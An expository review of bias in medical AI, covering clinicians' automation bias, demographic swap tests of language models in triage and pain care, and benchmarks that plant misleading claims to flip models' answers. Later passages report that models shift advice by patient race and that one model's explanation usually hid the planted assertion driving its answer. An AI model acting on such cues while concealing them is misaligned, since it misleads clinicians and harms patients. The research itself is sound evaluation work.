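Adding more readers, like enlarging a study, reduces variance but not the bias the readers share. If a majority vote decides the label, adding readers can even make errors more frequent. Suppose three doctors label each scan and each is wrong about 20% of ordinary scans. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about only 10%. But if a misleading referral note makes each of them wrong 60% of the time, and their errors are otherwise independent, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

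Doctors are likely to share a bias if they trained in the same place or read the same referral note. *Bias in artificial intelligence for medical imaging* (2025) warns that when a small group of experts labels a dataset, their biases and level of expertise can influence what the model learns. Asking a senior doctor to settle disagreements does not solve this, because readers do not disagree about a finding they all missed. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible example, in which researchers checked a language model's reading of 100 notes on patients with multiple sclerosis against an agreed set of human labels. About a quarter of the model's findings were absent from the labels, but a later review suggested that the human readers had overlooked some of them.

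### Following wrong advice

Automation bias can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or to fail to act because the system gave no prompt. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls these errors of commission and omission.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 20% of the time, moderately experienced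 ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

These gaps probably overstate the harm. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not tested the radiologists without AI. Correct suggestions may therefore have helped the radiologists reach 80%, in which case they would have scored lower unaided. Sánchez adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

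In an eye-tracking study of omission errors, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. When they had the prompts, they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study was small, and its organisers had chosen a set of cases with unusually many AI errors.

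Jabbour and colleagues published the largest of these experiments in JAMA in 2023. As The Hospitalist reported, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. They saw two cases without AI, six with predictions from either a standard model or a deliberately skewed one, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see an explanation with each prediction.

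Without AI, the clinicians were correct 73% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Skewed | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Without explanations, the skewed model reduced accuracy mainly by leading clinicians to diagnose diseases the patients did not have (lower specificity). The explanations showed which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. For the skewed model, these were unrelated to the disease, and the researchers had expected clinicians to notice. But the explanations recovered only about two of the 11 percentage points of accuracy lost.

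### Experiments with language models

A language model can explain its advice in words, which might be easier to check than a highlighted image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help. A plain answer raised it by 5.0 points and a list of five possible diagnoses by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

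Spitzer and colleagues concluded that explaining the reasoning helps doctors catch the model's errors, but their figures for wrong advice give this little support. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, the radiologists' answers matched the model's in about 30% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 31% with a plain answer. With a list of possible diagnoses, they matched its top diagnosis in 80%. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75% for the plain answer). The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after statistical adjustment for this difference, but it was not significant in the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. That comparison, however, left out cases where the format might have mattered most.

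Wrong advice from AI can still mislead doctors who have been trained to use it. In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult advice from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did not affect scores on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on the other three averaged about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

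A difficult case can mislead both a doctor and a model, so a matching answer does not prove that the doctor followed the model. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant generated suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in about half. When its suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% if not. Automation bias could therefore account for about 17 percentage points of the 55.8%, though the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.09).

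The evidence from real clinics is more reassuring but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot that helped with medical consultations, tested whether a classifier could distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The classifier performed little better than chance, which is evidence against doctors copying the chatbot's output wholesale. The test would probably not detect a doctor who occasionally accepted a wrong suggestion, which is the error that the other experiments provoked on purpose.

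Doctors may trust AI systems no more than they trust people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Rejecting good advice

The opposite error is to ignore correct advice. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject find "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and that this tendency is strongest in highly trained experts.

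Rejecting a model's correct advice can cause more wrong diagnoses than automation bias. As an invented example, suppose a doctor working alone is right in 750 of 1,000 cases and a model is right in 900, with independent errors. The model will be right in 225 of the 250 cases the doctor gets wrong, and wrong in 75 of the 750 the doctor gets right. If the doctor accepts 40% of the useful corrections and 60% of the harmful ones, the doctor gains 90 correct diagnoses and loses 45, for a total of 795. Rejecting good advice leaves 135 cases misdiagnosed, three times as many as following bad advice does.

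In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases using ordinary reference sources, either alone or with GPT-4. The doctors' median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked poor questions, but the trial did not measure which. Barone and colleagues contrast this trial with one in which 92 doctors made treatment decisions, where GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case.

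According to epocrates, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that combining people with a model improved results when the people performed better than the model, and worsened results when the model performed better. This fits the idea that people can judge advice best on tasks they are already good at. Telling doctors to be more sceptical of AI would therefore reduce automation bias but could also make them reject more good suggestions.

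### Why the order of readings matters

Researchers often measure the effect of AI by having the same doctors read cases with and without it. This removes differences in skill between groups, but the first reading can affect the second.

In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases alone and then diagnosed the same cases again on the same day with a language model's help. Any improvement could come from the model or from seeing the cases a second time. A comparison group that read the cases twice without AI would have helped to separate the two effects.

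Reading with AI first creates a different problem, because people may keep making the model's errors. Vicente and Matute tested this with an invented disease. Volunteers judged whether tissue samples were diseased by whether dark or light cells were more common in each image. A fictitious AI gave advice that was always wrong for samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells and correct for all others. People working without the AI seldom made mistakes.

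In an experiment with 199 online volunteers, those with the AI misclassified 35% of the problem samples, compared with 6% for those without it. After the researchers switched the AI off, the rates were 18% and 5%. The volunteers who had used the AI were also more likely to extend its error to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

Another experiment, with 197 volunteers, varied the order. The table gives the error rate for the problem samples.

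| Order | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | 37% | 33% |
| AI second | 37% | 7% |

The study would have found that AI added four percentage points to the error rate if everyone had used it first, and 30 if everyone had used it second. Having half of the readers use the AI first and half use it second, a common precaution, would not have solved the problem here. The average error rates would have been 37% with AI and 20% without it, a difference of 17 points. The comparison least affected by carry-over uses only the first phase, because neither group had any earlier experience in the study, and it gives a difference of 30 points.

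A washout period, a gap between the two readings, gives readers time to forget individual cases but may not remove a habit. The volunteers were not clinicians and went straight from one phase to the next, so the experiment cannot show how long the effect would last in a hospital.

Some evidence suggests that regular use of AI also changes how doctors work without it. Sánchez discusses a Polish study of 19 doctors who used AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. Other changes over those months might explain the fall. If AI caused the fall, a study that uses such doctors to measure unaided performance will overstate how much AI helps doctors who have never used it.

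### Researchers' own judgement

An assessor who grades free-text diagnoses and knows which doctors had AI may judge those doctors' answers more generously. Suppose 60 of every 100 answers are clearly right, 20 are clearly wrong and 20 are debatable, both with and without AI. If the assessor accepts 14 of the debatable answers from doctors with AI and 8 from those without, the scores are 74% and 68%. The six-point difference results from differential misclassification, which damages the study's internal validity however many cases the researchers add.

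Blinding prevents this by hiding from assessors which group an answer came from. In the study by Cusacovich and colleagues, three independent family doctors judged the diagnoses without knowing whether the AI's suggestions had been visible. The data analysts did know, but they worked from decisions the assessors had already finalised. The doctors in the consultations could not be blinded, and knowing they had no help from the AI may have led some to try harder or give up sooner.

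Researchers also have to choose a measure of success. In the same study, the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without it, a significant difference (P = 0.01). It came first in 57% with AI and 47.8% without, a difference that was not significant (P = 0.08). The researchers chose the top-three measure as their main outcome, arguing that these consultations end before laboratory tests, when the correct diagnosis mainly needs to be on the list. That argument is reasonable, but the study was not publicly registered, so it is harder to check when they made the choice. At least one of the researchers was affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. The doctors without AI could not use any reference sources, which made the comparison more favourable to the product than a comparison with ordinary practice would be.

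If researchers are free to choose a measure after seeing the results, chance will often supply a success. With *k* independent measures and no real effect, the probability that at least one is significant at the 5% level is

1 − 0.95^k

When there is no real effect, a study that tests five independent measures at the 5% significance level has a 23% chance of at least one false positive. Measures from the same study usually overlap, which lowers this chance, but if researchers pick the measure with the best result, it will still tend to overstate the effect.

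The choice of statistical adjustments can also change the estimate. Spitzer and colleagues reported three estimates of the effect of step-by-step reasoning: 12.2 percentage points in the main analysis, 15.1 after adjustment for the radiologists' backgrounds, and 4.6 after adjustment for factors such as decision time and the length of the text. The last adjustment is questionable, because reading an explanation takes time and adjusting for that time may remove part of the effect.

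Favourable wording can mislead readers even if the numbers are sound. Vicente and Matute (2026) write in the abstract of *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* that emphasising the AI's risk of error, more than its accuracy, made people less likely to follow its mistakes and acquire its biases. In the experiment behind this statement, 175 students did the cell-counting task. While using the AI, students told that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the problem samples, compared with 20% for those told that 80% were correct and 29% for those told neither. The difference between the two messages was not significant. Once the AI was off, the rates were 7%, 13% and 19%, and the groups did not differ significantly.

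The student experiment does not establish that one message works better than the other, even for the students who took part, although the pattern is in the predicted direction. A later experiment in the paper found that a general warning reduced how much bias people acquired. In a further experiment, people who were warned still made more errors with the AI than people who worked without it.

### Implicit prejudice

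None of these errors requires feelings about a social group. A doctor who anchors on a referral note may do so equally for all patients. Implicit prejudice is an automatic negative association with a group, such as Black or overweight people, that a person may not endorse or notice. It can also lead to errors of judgement, but those errors depend on the patient's group.

Researchers usually measure implicit bias with the Implicit Association Test (IAT). People sort words and faces by pressing one of two keys. The test measures whether they are faster when, for example, Black faces share a key with pleasant words or with unpleasant ones. Psychologists disagree about how well the scores predict behaviour.

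*Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test: III* (Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues, 2009) found an average correlation of 0.24 between racial IAT scores and behaviour or other outcomes. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) found about 0.15 and concluded that the test predicted these outcomes no better than asking people about their attitudes. The estimates differ mostly because Greenwald's team counted only correlations that they had theoretical reasons to expect, while Oswald's team included many others.

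With either correlation, the test predicts an individual's behaviour poorly. If scores and behaviour follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.24 means that about 58% of people with above-average scores will also discriminate more than average, compared with 55% for a correlation of 0.15 and 50% for a test unrelated to behaviour. Greenwald and his colleagues replied that effects of this size still matter to society when they affect many people or the same person repeatedly.

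A larger meta-analysis, *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2019), covered 217 research reports and 36,071 participants. It found that IAT scores helped somewhat to predict intergroup behaviour beyond what people's stated attitudes could. The correlation between IAT scores and behaviour varied with the method, from 0.02 in six studies with the least suitable designs to 0.37 in 13 with the most suitable.

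Reviews also disagree about whether clinicians' implicit bias affects care. *Implicit bias in healthcare professionals* (FitzGerald and Hurst, 2017) reviewed 42 articles, 35 of which found implicit bias, and reported that every study that looked for a link between the level of bias and poorer care had found one. *A Systematic Review of the Impact of Physician Implicit Racial Bias on Clinical Decision Making* (Dehon, Weiss and colleagues, 2017) examined nine studies and concluded that many doctors had an implicit preference for white people but that it did not appear to affect their decisions. The second review was narrower, covering only race and medical decisions, and a doctor's bias might affect how they speak to a patient without changing the prescription. A doctor's score on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) is therefore weak evidence of whether their recorded diagnoses are fair.

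Clinicians can also treat groups unequally because of a model's bias rather than their own. Vicente and Matute describe an experiment by Adam and colleagues on responses to mental health emergencies. People who received no advice made unbiased decisions, but an algorithm's biased recommendations strongly influenced both experts and non-experts.

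## Do language models judge identical patients differently?

The experiment by Adam and colleagues showed that biased recommendations can sway even experts, so doctors who consult language models need to know whether the advice depends on who the patient is. In several large tests, models changed their advice when the only difference in the case was a word describing the patient's race, income or housing. The size and direction of the change vary with the model and the decision, and one of the most careful recent tests found almost no change.

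### The counterfactual swap test

In a counterfactual swap test, researchers give a model the same case twice with only a demographic word changed, and compare the outputs. If *Y* is the output, such as a triage level, the effect of replacing word *a* with word *b* is

effect = average over all cases of [Y(case with b) − Y(case with a)]

Gaps between real groups of patients can have many causes, as the dispute over chest X-rays showed. In a swap test, the symptoms, vital signs and history are identical, so a systematic difference in the outputs must come from the swapped word.

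A model can show no difference on a swap test and still serve one group worse than the other. For example, the biased care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined would have passed, because race was not among its inputs. A swap test also cannot detect a misleading oximeter reading, because both copies of the case contain the same reading.

Language models also choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a model recommends a strong opioid in 30% of runs, two runs of an identical prompt will disagree 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, of the time. The flip rate, the share of prompt pairs in which the answer changes, could therefore be 42% even if the demographic word had no effect. Researchers can measure this random disagreement by repeating prompts unchanged. They can also check whether the changes favour one group more often,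 since random changes should favour each group about equally.

### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published one of the largest medical swap tests in Nature Medicine in 2025. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 versions of the patient description, and collected over 1.7 million outputs. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients. These patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for the number of comparisons.

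*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller version of the study, gives a better idea of how large the differences are. It used 500 cases, 23 patient descriptions and a control version that described no group. The largest differences were in mental health, where GPT-4o, for example, was 73% more likely to recommend an assessment for homeless patients than for control patients. The differences in triage were much smaller. With all models combined, Black, homeless, Native American and transgender patients had urgency scores 0.015 to 0.018 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, which amounts to 15 to 18 more "urgent" answers per 1,000 patients.

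### Teams of models

Some developers now combine several copies of a model into a team, hoping that discussion will correct individual errors. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether discussion also corrects the effect of race. They took 120 real emergency cases from a version of the MIMIC database and inserted one word, so that "a 47-year-old male" became "a 47-year-old Black male". Five copies of a model, called agents, each chose a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, read some of the others' answers and revised their own twice. A final step then used their answers to make the team's decision.

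Before any discussion, changing the patient's race from white to Black altered the triage level in 6.2% to 10.6% of readings. The table shows the direction of these changes for the five model families, with 1,440 readings per family.

| Model | Readings changed | More urgent for Black patient | More urgent for white patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 |
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 |
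| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 |

Random variation could explain some of these changes but not the imbalance. If Qwen3's 25 changes in favour of white patients were noise, about 25 of the 80 in favour of Black patients probably were too. That leaves a net shift of 55 readings, or 3.8%. The net shift for the other models ranges from 2.6% to 7.0%. The readings come from repeated runs of the same 120 cases, so they are better evidence of how consistent the models are than of how the result would carry over to other patients.

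The researchers arranged the teams in four ways: every agent read all the others, each read its two neighbours in a ring, each read only the one before it in a chain, or all communicated through a central agent. In all 20 combinations of model and arrangement, the teams' final decisions were more urgent on average for Black patients, by 0.019 to 0.069 triage levels. A gap of 0.05 is the same as moving one patient in 20 up one level. Discussion did not remove the gap because the agents shared the bias, just as adding more readers does not remove a bias that all the readers share.

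Checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because each model's average error was nearly the same for the Black and white versions of the 60 cases that had a reliable triage level to compare against.

Instructing the final step to ignore demographics changed the gap by at most 0.02 levels and did not consistently narrow it. Removing the race word from the text at that step did no better, because the agents' triage numbers already reflected race. When the researchers told every agent to watch for its own stereotypes, the gap grew in 17 of the 20 combinations.

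Giving each of the five agents a different version of the patient (white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or no race stated) worked best. In teams where every agent read all the others, the gap between the agent given the Black patient and the one given the white patient was 67% to 94% smaller than the gap in the ordinary team. In the chain, where the five views were never combined, the gap grew in three of the five models.

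These percentages measure disagreement within the team. The final decision could not depend on the patient's race, because the team received the same five versions whoever the patient was. Wang and colleagues found that leaving race out of every prompt also removed the gap, with about the same accuracy. The five-version method might be more useful when a record contains clues to race that are hard to delete, but the experiment did not test this.

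### Do models copy human prejudice?

The models in the two triage studies treated Black patients' symptoms as more serious, which doesn't fit a common explanation for such gaps, that models learn from the records and writings of a health system that treats some groups worse and then repeat its prejudices. In the United States, minority patients receive less treatment for pain than white patients, according to research reviewed in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026). A model that simply copied this pattern would treat a Black patient's symptoms as less serious.

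Another possible explanation is that medical writing often reports worse outcomes for Black patients, so a model may have learned to treat the word "Black" as a sign of higher risk. Developers also train models to respond carefully when a prompt mentions race, and this training may overcorrect. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the words "Hispanic" and "Asian" also led to more urgent triage in nearly every combination, which fits a general response to minority labels better than an association between one group and certain diseases. Neither study tested these explanations directly.

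Copying remains a plausible explanation for other decisions. Wealthier patients often have better access to expensive scans, and the extra mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients fit an old stereotype. A report on bias therefore needs to give the direction of the difference for each group and each decision. The overall "bias score" in the 2024 version of Omar's study used absolute differences, so it counted extra care and reduced care alike.

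More urgent care is not always better for patients. It can lead to unnecessary tests and admissions, and it makes other patients wait longer.

### An audit that found almost no difference

Young and Matthews tested 17 models, some with more than one setting, on six pain cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. The patient was a man or woman of one of four races, and the prompt either stated the patient's sex and race or implied them with a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In the 50 clinicians' cases, no difference in pain ratings exceeded 0.17 points.

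In the audit, changing the patient's identity altered answers only slightly more often than repeating the same prompt did, typically by half a percentage point. The choice of model mattered far more. For the same white male patients, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models.

The results for opioids are less conclusive. The smallest gap the researchers could rule out in every comparison was about 16 percentage points. Nine of the 17 model settings tested on the clinicians' cases also offered white men an opioid at least 95% of the time, so other patients could hardly have been offered one more often.

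This audit and the triage studies conflict less than they appear to. The opioid results are uncertain enough that they could include a net shift of 3% to 7%, like the one in triage. Within individual models, six differences remained significant after a less strict correction, and all six were higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients, the same direction as in triage.

Two details of the audit show how easily a swap test can mislead. In a pilot, the cases stated the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied that number every time, so race could not affect their ratings. Later, one small model seemed to rate other patients' pain higher than white men's. The average difference was 0.133 points when the white man was called Greg Baker, but 0.010 when he was called Todd Walsh. If the audit had used only one name per group, the researchers could have mistaken an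 effect of the name Greg Baker for an effect of race.

### Do the results apply to the strongest models?

Wang and colleagues tested medium-sized open models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Young and Matthews included much larger open models, but only smaller proprietary ones, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. None of these studies tested the most capable proprietary models of late 2026.

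In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on children's emergency cases, adding one phrase at a time about matters such as race, insurance or how the child arrived. Larger models and models trained on medical text were not consistently less likely to change their triage level. The base version of one seven-billion-parameter model changed its level in 16.0% of comparisons, but only 5.3% after the researchers trained it further on triage cases. How developers train a model may therefore matter more than its size.

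*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* tested models, including stronger proprietary ones, on dental X-rays. It compared their answers when the prompt described the patient's background with their answers when it did not. The table shows how often the answer changed, out of 7,050 comparisons per model.

| Answer | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
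|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Pain management | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Treatment plan | 9.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Diagnosis | 7.4% | 14.1% | 3.2% |

The near-zero flip rates for pain management agree with Young and Matthews. The higher rates for diagnosis are harder to interpret, because a flip rate includes random changes and does not show which patients benefited. Even so, the same model can be very consistent on one decision and inconsistent on another, so a good result for pain management does not show that the model is consistent on diagnosis.

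### Baselines and justified differences

Researchers can compare a described patient either with a patient from another group or with one whose group the prompt does not mention. Suppose a model recommends a scan for 40% of patients with no stated race, 50% of those described as white and 50% of those described as Black. The model seems to favour both groups over patients with no stated race, but it treats Black and white patients alike. Mentioning race at all may have made the case seem more complicated. Including a prompt that omits race helps researchers detect this kind of reaction, but they need to compare the groups directly to find a gap between them.

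*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), Young and Matthews's audit of gender bias in emergency triage, changes the patient's gender. As a further check, it also replaces some names with others of the same gender and race, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". If these name swaps change triage as often as changing the gender does, the model is probably reacting to the wording rather than to gender.

A different answer can also be medically correct. EQUITRIAGE excludes pregnancy, prostate problems and other conditions for which swapping the patient's sex would make no sense. Ancestry can be relevant too. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost marks for bias when it mentioned a patient's African descent while diagnosing a kidney disease, although its reasoning was clinically appropriate. Nearly all the other bias scores in that benchmark were perfect, but its questions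 were not designed to provoke bias.

Social circumstances are harder to judge. A doctor may reasonably keep a homeless patient in hospital because the patient has nowhere to recover, but homelessness alone does not justify a psychiatric assessment for someone with a sprained ankle. Researchers can avoid some disputes by asking clinicians, before the test, which details should affect each decision.

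### Are written cases like real care?

Written cases leave out much of what happens in a clinic. The vignettes in Omar's 2024 study came from another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two doctors reviewed 200 of the 500. Real notes are longer and messier, and may describe patients from different groups in different ways. A model that ignores an isolated race label could still respond to those differences, so a test that swaps only the label could understate the gap in practice.

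A test's format may also exaggerate a gap. Many tests require a single answer, while a doctor would more often ask a model for several possible diagnoses. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* notes that forcing a model to name one diagnosis may amplify bias by preventing it from expressing uncertainty. However, some automated triage systems also require a single category, so the format is realistic for them.

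### Misleading cues in examination questions

Language models can also make errors that resemble psychological bias. Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models*, introduced a test for this called BiasMedQA. They took 1,273 questions from the American medical licensing examination and added one sentence in favour of a wrong answer. There were seven kinds of sentence:

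- Recency: the doctor recently diagnosed a similar patient with it.
- Confirmation: the doctor is initially confident that it is correct.
- Frequency: doctors most often diagnose it in such cases.
- Status quo: the hospital has used it for ten years.
- Self-diagnosis: the patient is convinced of it.
- False consensus: most colleagues believe it.
- Cultural: herbal treatment for it is common in the patient's culture.

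GPT-4, the best of the six models tested, answered 72.7% of the original questions correctly. Adding the frequency sentence reduced its accuracy to 62.7%, and a short warning about that kind of error brought it back to 72.0%. The confirmation sentence had almost no effect on GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was much less reliable, and its accuracy fell from 49.7% to 23.9% when it was told that most colleagues preferred the wrong answer.

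Some of these changes may be more rational than they look. Suppose a model assigns the right answer three times the probability of a particular wrong one, and is then told that most colleagues favour the wrong one. If colleagues are four times as likely to agree on an answer when it is right as when it is wrong, the odds of the right answer against the wrong one become 3 to 4, and the model should switch. Switching lowers its score on BiasMedQA because the colleagues described in the questions are always wrong. The herbal-treatment sentence carries almost no information about the diagnosis, so changing an answer because of it is more clearly an error.

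### Misleading context and newer models

Newer models do better on the original test, though not uniformly. *HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests, found that o4-mini answered 92.5% of the unaltered questions correctly, and its accuracy fell by only 1.9 percentage points on average when the misleading sentences were added. DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by 25 points when only the frequency sentence was added.

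More persuasive falsehoods still mislead strong models. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) added an invented medical claim that supported a wrong answer, such as a false rule attributed to a guideline. Across 11 model settings, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning changed 36% of its originally correct answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning changed 65%. When the prompt contained a true statement supporting the right answer and false ones supporting all the others, average accuracy was 70.5%. Clinicians who reviewed a sample judged the original answer still correct in 84% of cases, so a few of the changes may have been reasonable.

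A claim can mislead a model without supporting evidence. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, found that GPT-5.4 chose the suggested wrong answer 21% of the time after reading invented evidence for it, but 49% of the time after a bare assertion that it was correct. The assertion raised the share of such answers by 71 percentage points when it came from an authority, but by only 4 when it came from the patient.

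Models can also fixate on a wrong idea when no false information has been planted. In an example from *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly inferred from a patient's medicines that the patient had a weak immune system, but wrongly assumed HIV was the cause. It then focused on a cancer associated with HIV and missed the more likely diagnosis, a relapse of lymphoma.

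Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 management problems, none of them medical, and found no reliable reduction in bias as the models reasoned for longer. Anchoring was the only bias that went in the same direction as it does in people. Asking the models to restate the starting figure before answering reduced anchoring on all five relevant problems, but five are too few to establish the effect.

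Misleading cues seem to affect models more than demographic words do. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) used software to search for changes that would alter a model's advice. Misleading cues altered the advice in 81% of cases, and changes to the patient's identity did so in 24%.

A doctor may not be able to tell that a cue has influenced the answer. In a subset of the questions that Linzmayer and Elhadad used, GPT-5.4's visible response did not mention the bare assertion 87% of the time, and 61% of those responses gave the wrong answer that the assertion suggested. A doctor prone to automation bias would have little reason to doubt such a response.

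## When is a difference between patient groups unfair?

Swap tests and comparisons of missed diagnoses measure how much a model's outputs or errors differ between groups. Whether a difference is unfair also depends on its cause, its consequences for patients, and which kinds of equality matter most. Researchers have proposed several statistical definitions of fairness, but a model generally cannot satisfy them all when a disease is more common in one group than in another, and choosing between them is a moral decision.

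### Three definitions and a conflict

Most of the debate concerns three definitions:

- Equal selection rates: the model flags the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates: the model has the same sensitivity in each group, and the same specificity.
- Equal calibration: among patients with the same score, the same share of each group turns out to be ill.

For a test that gives only a positive or negative result, equal calibration means that positive results are right equally often in each group, and the same is true of negative results.

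Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in two groups of 1,000 patients. The disease affects 20% of group A and 5% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 50 |
| Ill and flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Healthy and flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Share of the group flagged | 24% | 13.5% |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 67% | 30% |

The error rates are equal, but a positive result is right 67% of the time in group A and 30% of the time in group B. The selection rates also differ. Flagging 24% of group B to match group A would make positive results in B even less reliable, because at most 50 of the 240 flagged patients could be ill.

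Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expresses the conflict in one equation. If *p* is the prevalence in a group and PPV (the positive predictive value) is the share of positive results that are right, then

false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV and the same sensitivity but a different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ. To reach a PPV of 67% in group B without losing sensitivity, the test would need a false positive rate of 2.1% instead of 10%. Keeping the rate at 10% would require a sensitivity of 380%, which is impossible.

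Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk score was right equally often for both groups. In the data, from one Florida county, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With rates that far apart, a score that passed the company's test could not also have equal error rates for both groups.

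### The general result

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version for risk scores that does not depend on any cut-off. In place of equal error rates, they required ill patients to have the same average score in both groups, and healthy patients likewise. Call these averages *y* for the ill and *x* for the healthy. In a group with prevalence *p*, the average score of all the patients is p × y + (1 − p) × x. Calibration makes this equal to *p*, because predicted and observed illness have to match overall. Rearranging gives

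x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

The left side is the same in both groups, but the right side differs if the prevalence does. The only exception is when *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means the model gives every ill patient a score of 100% and every healthy patient a score of 0%.

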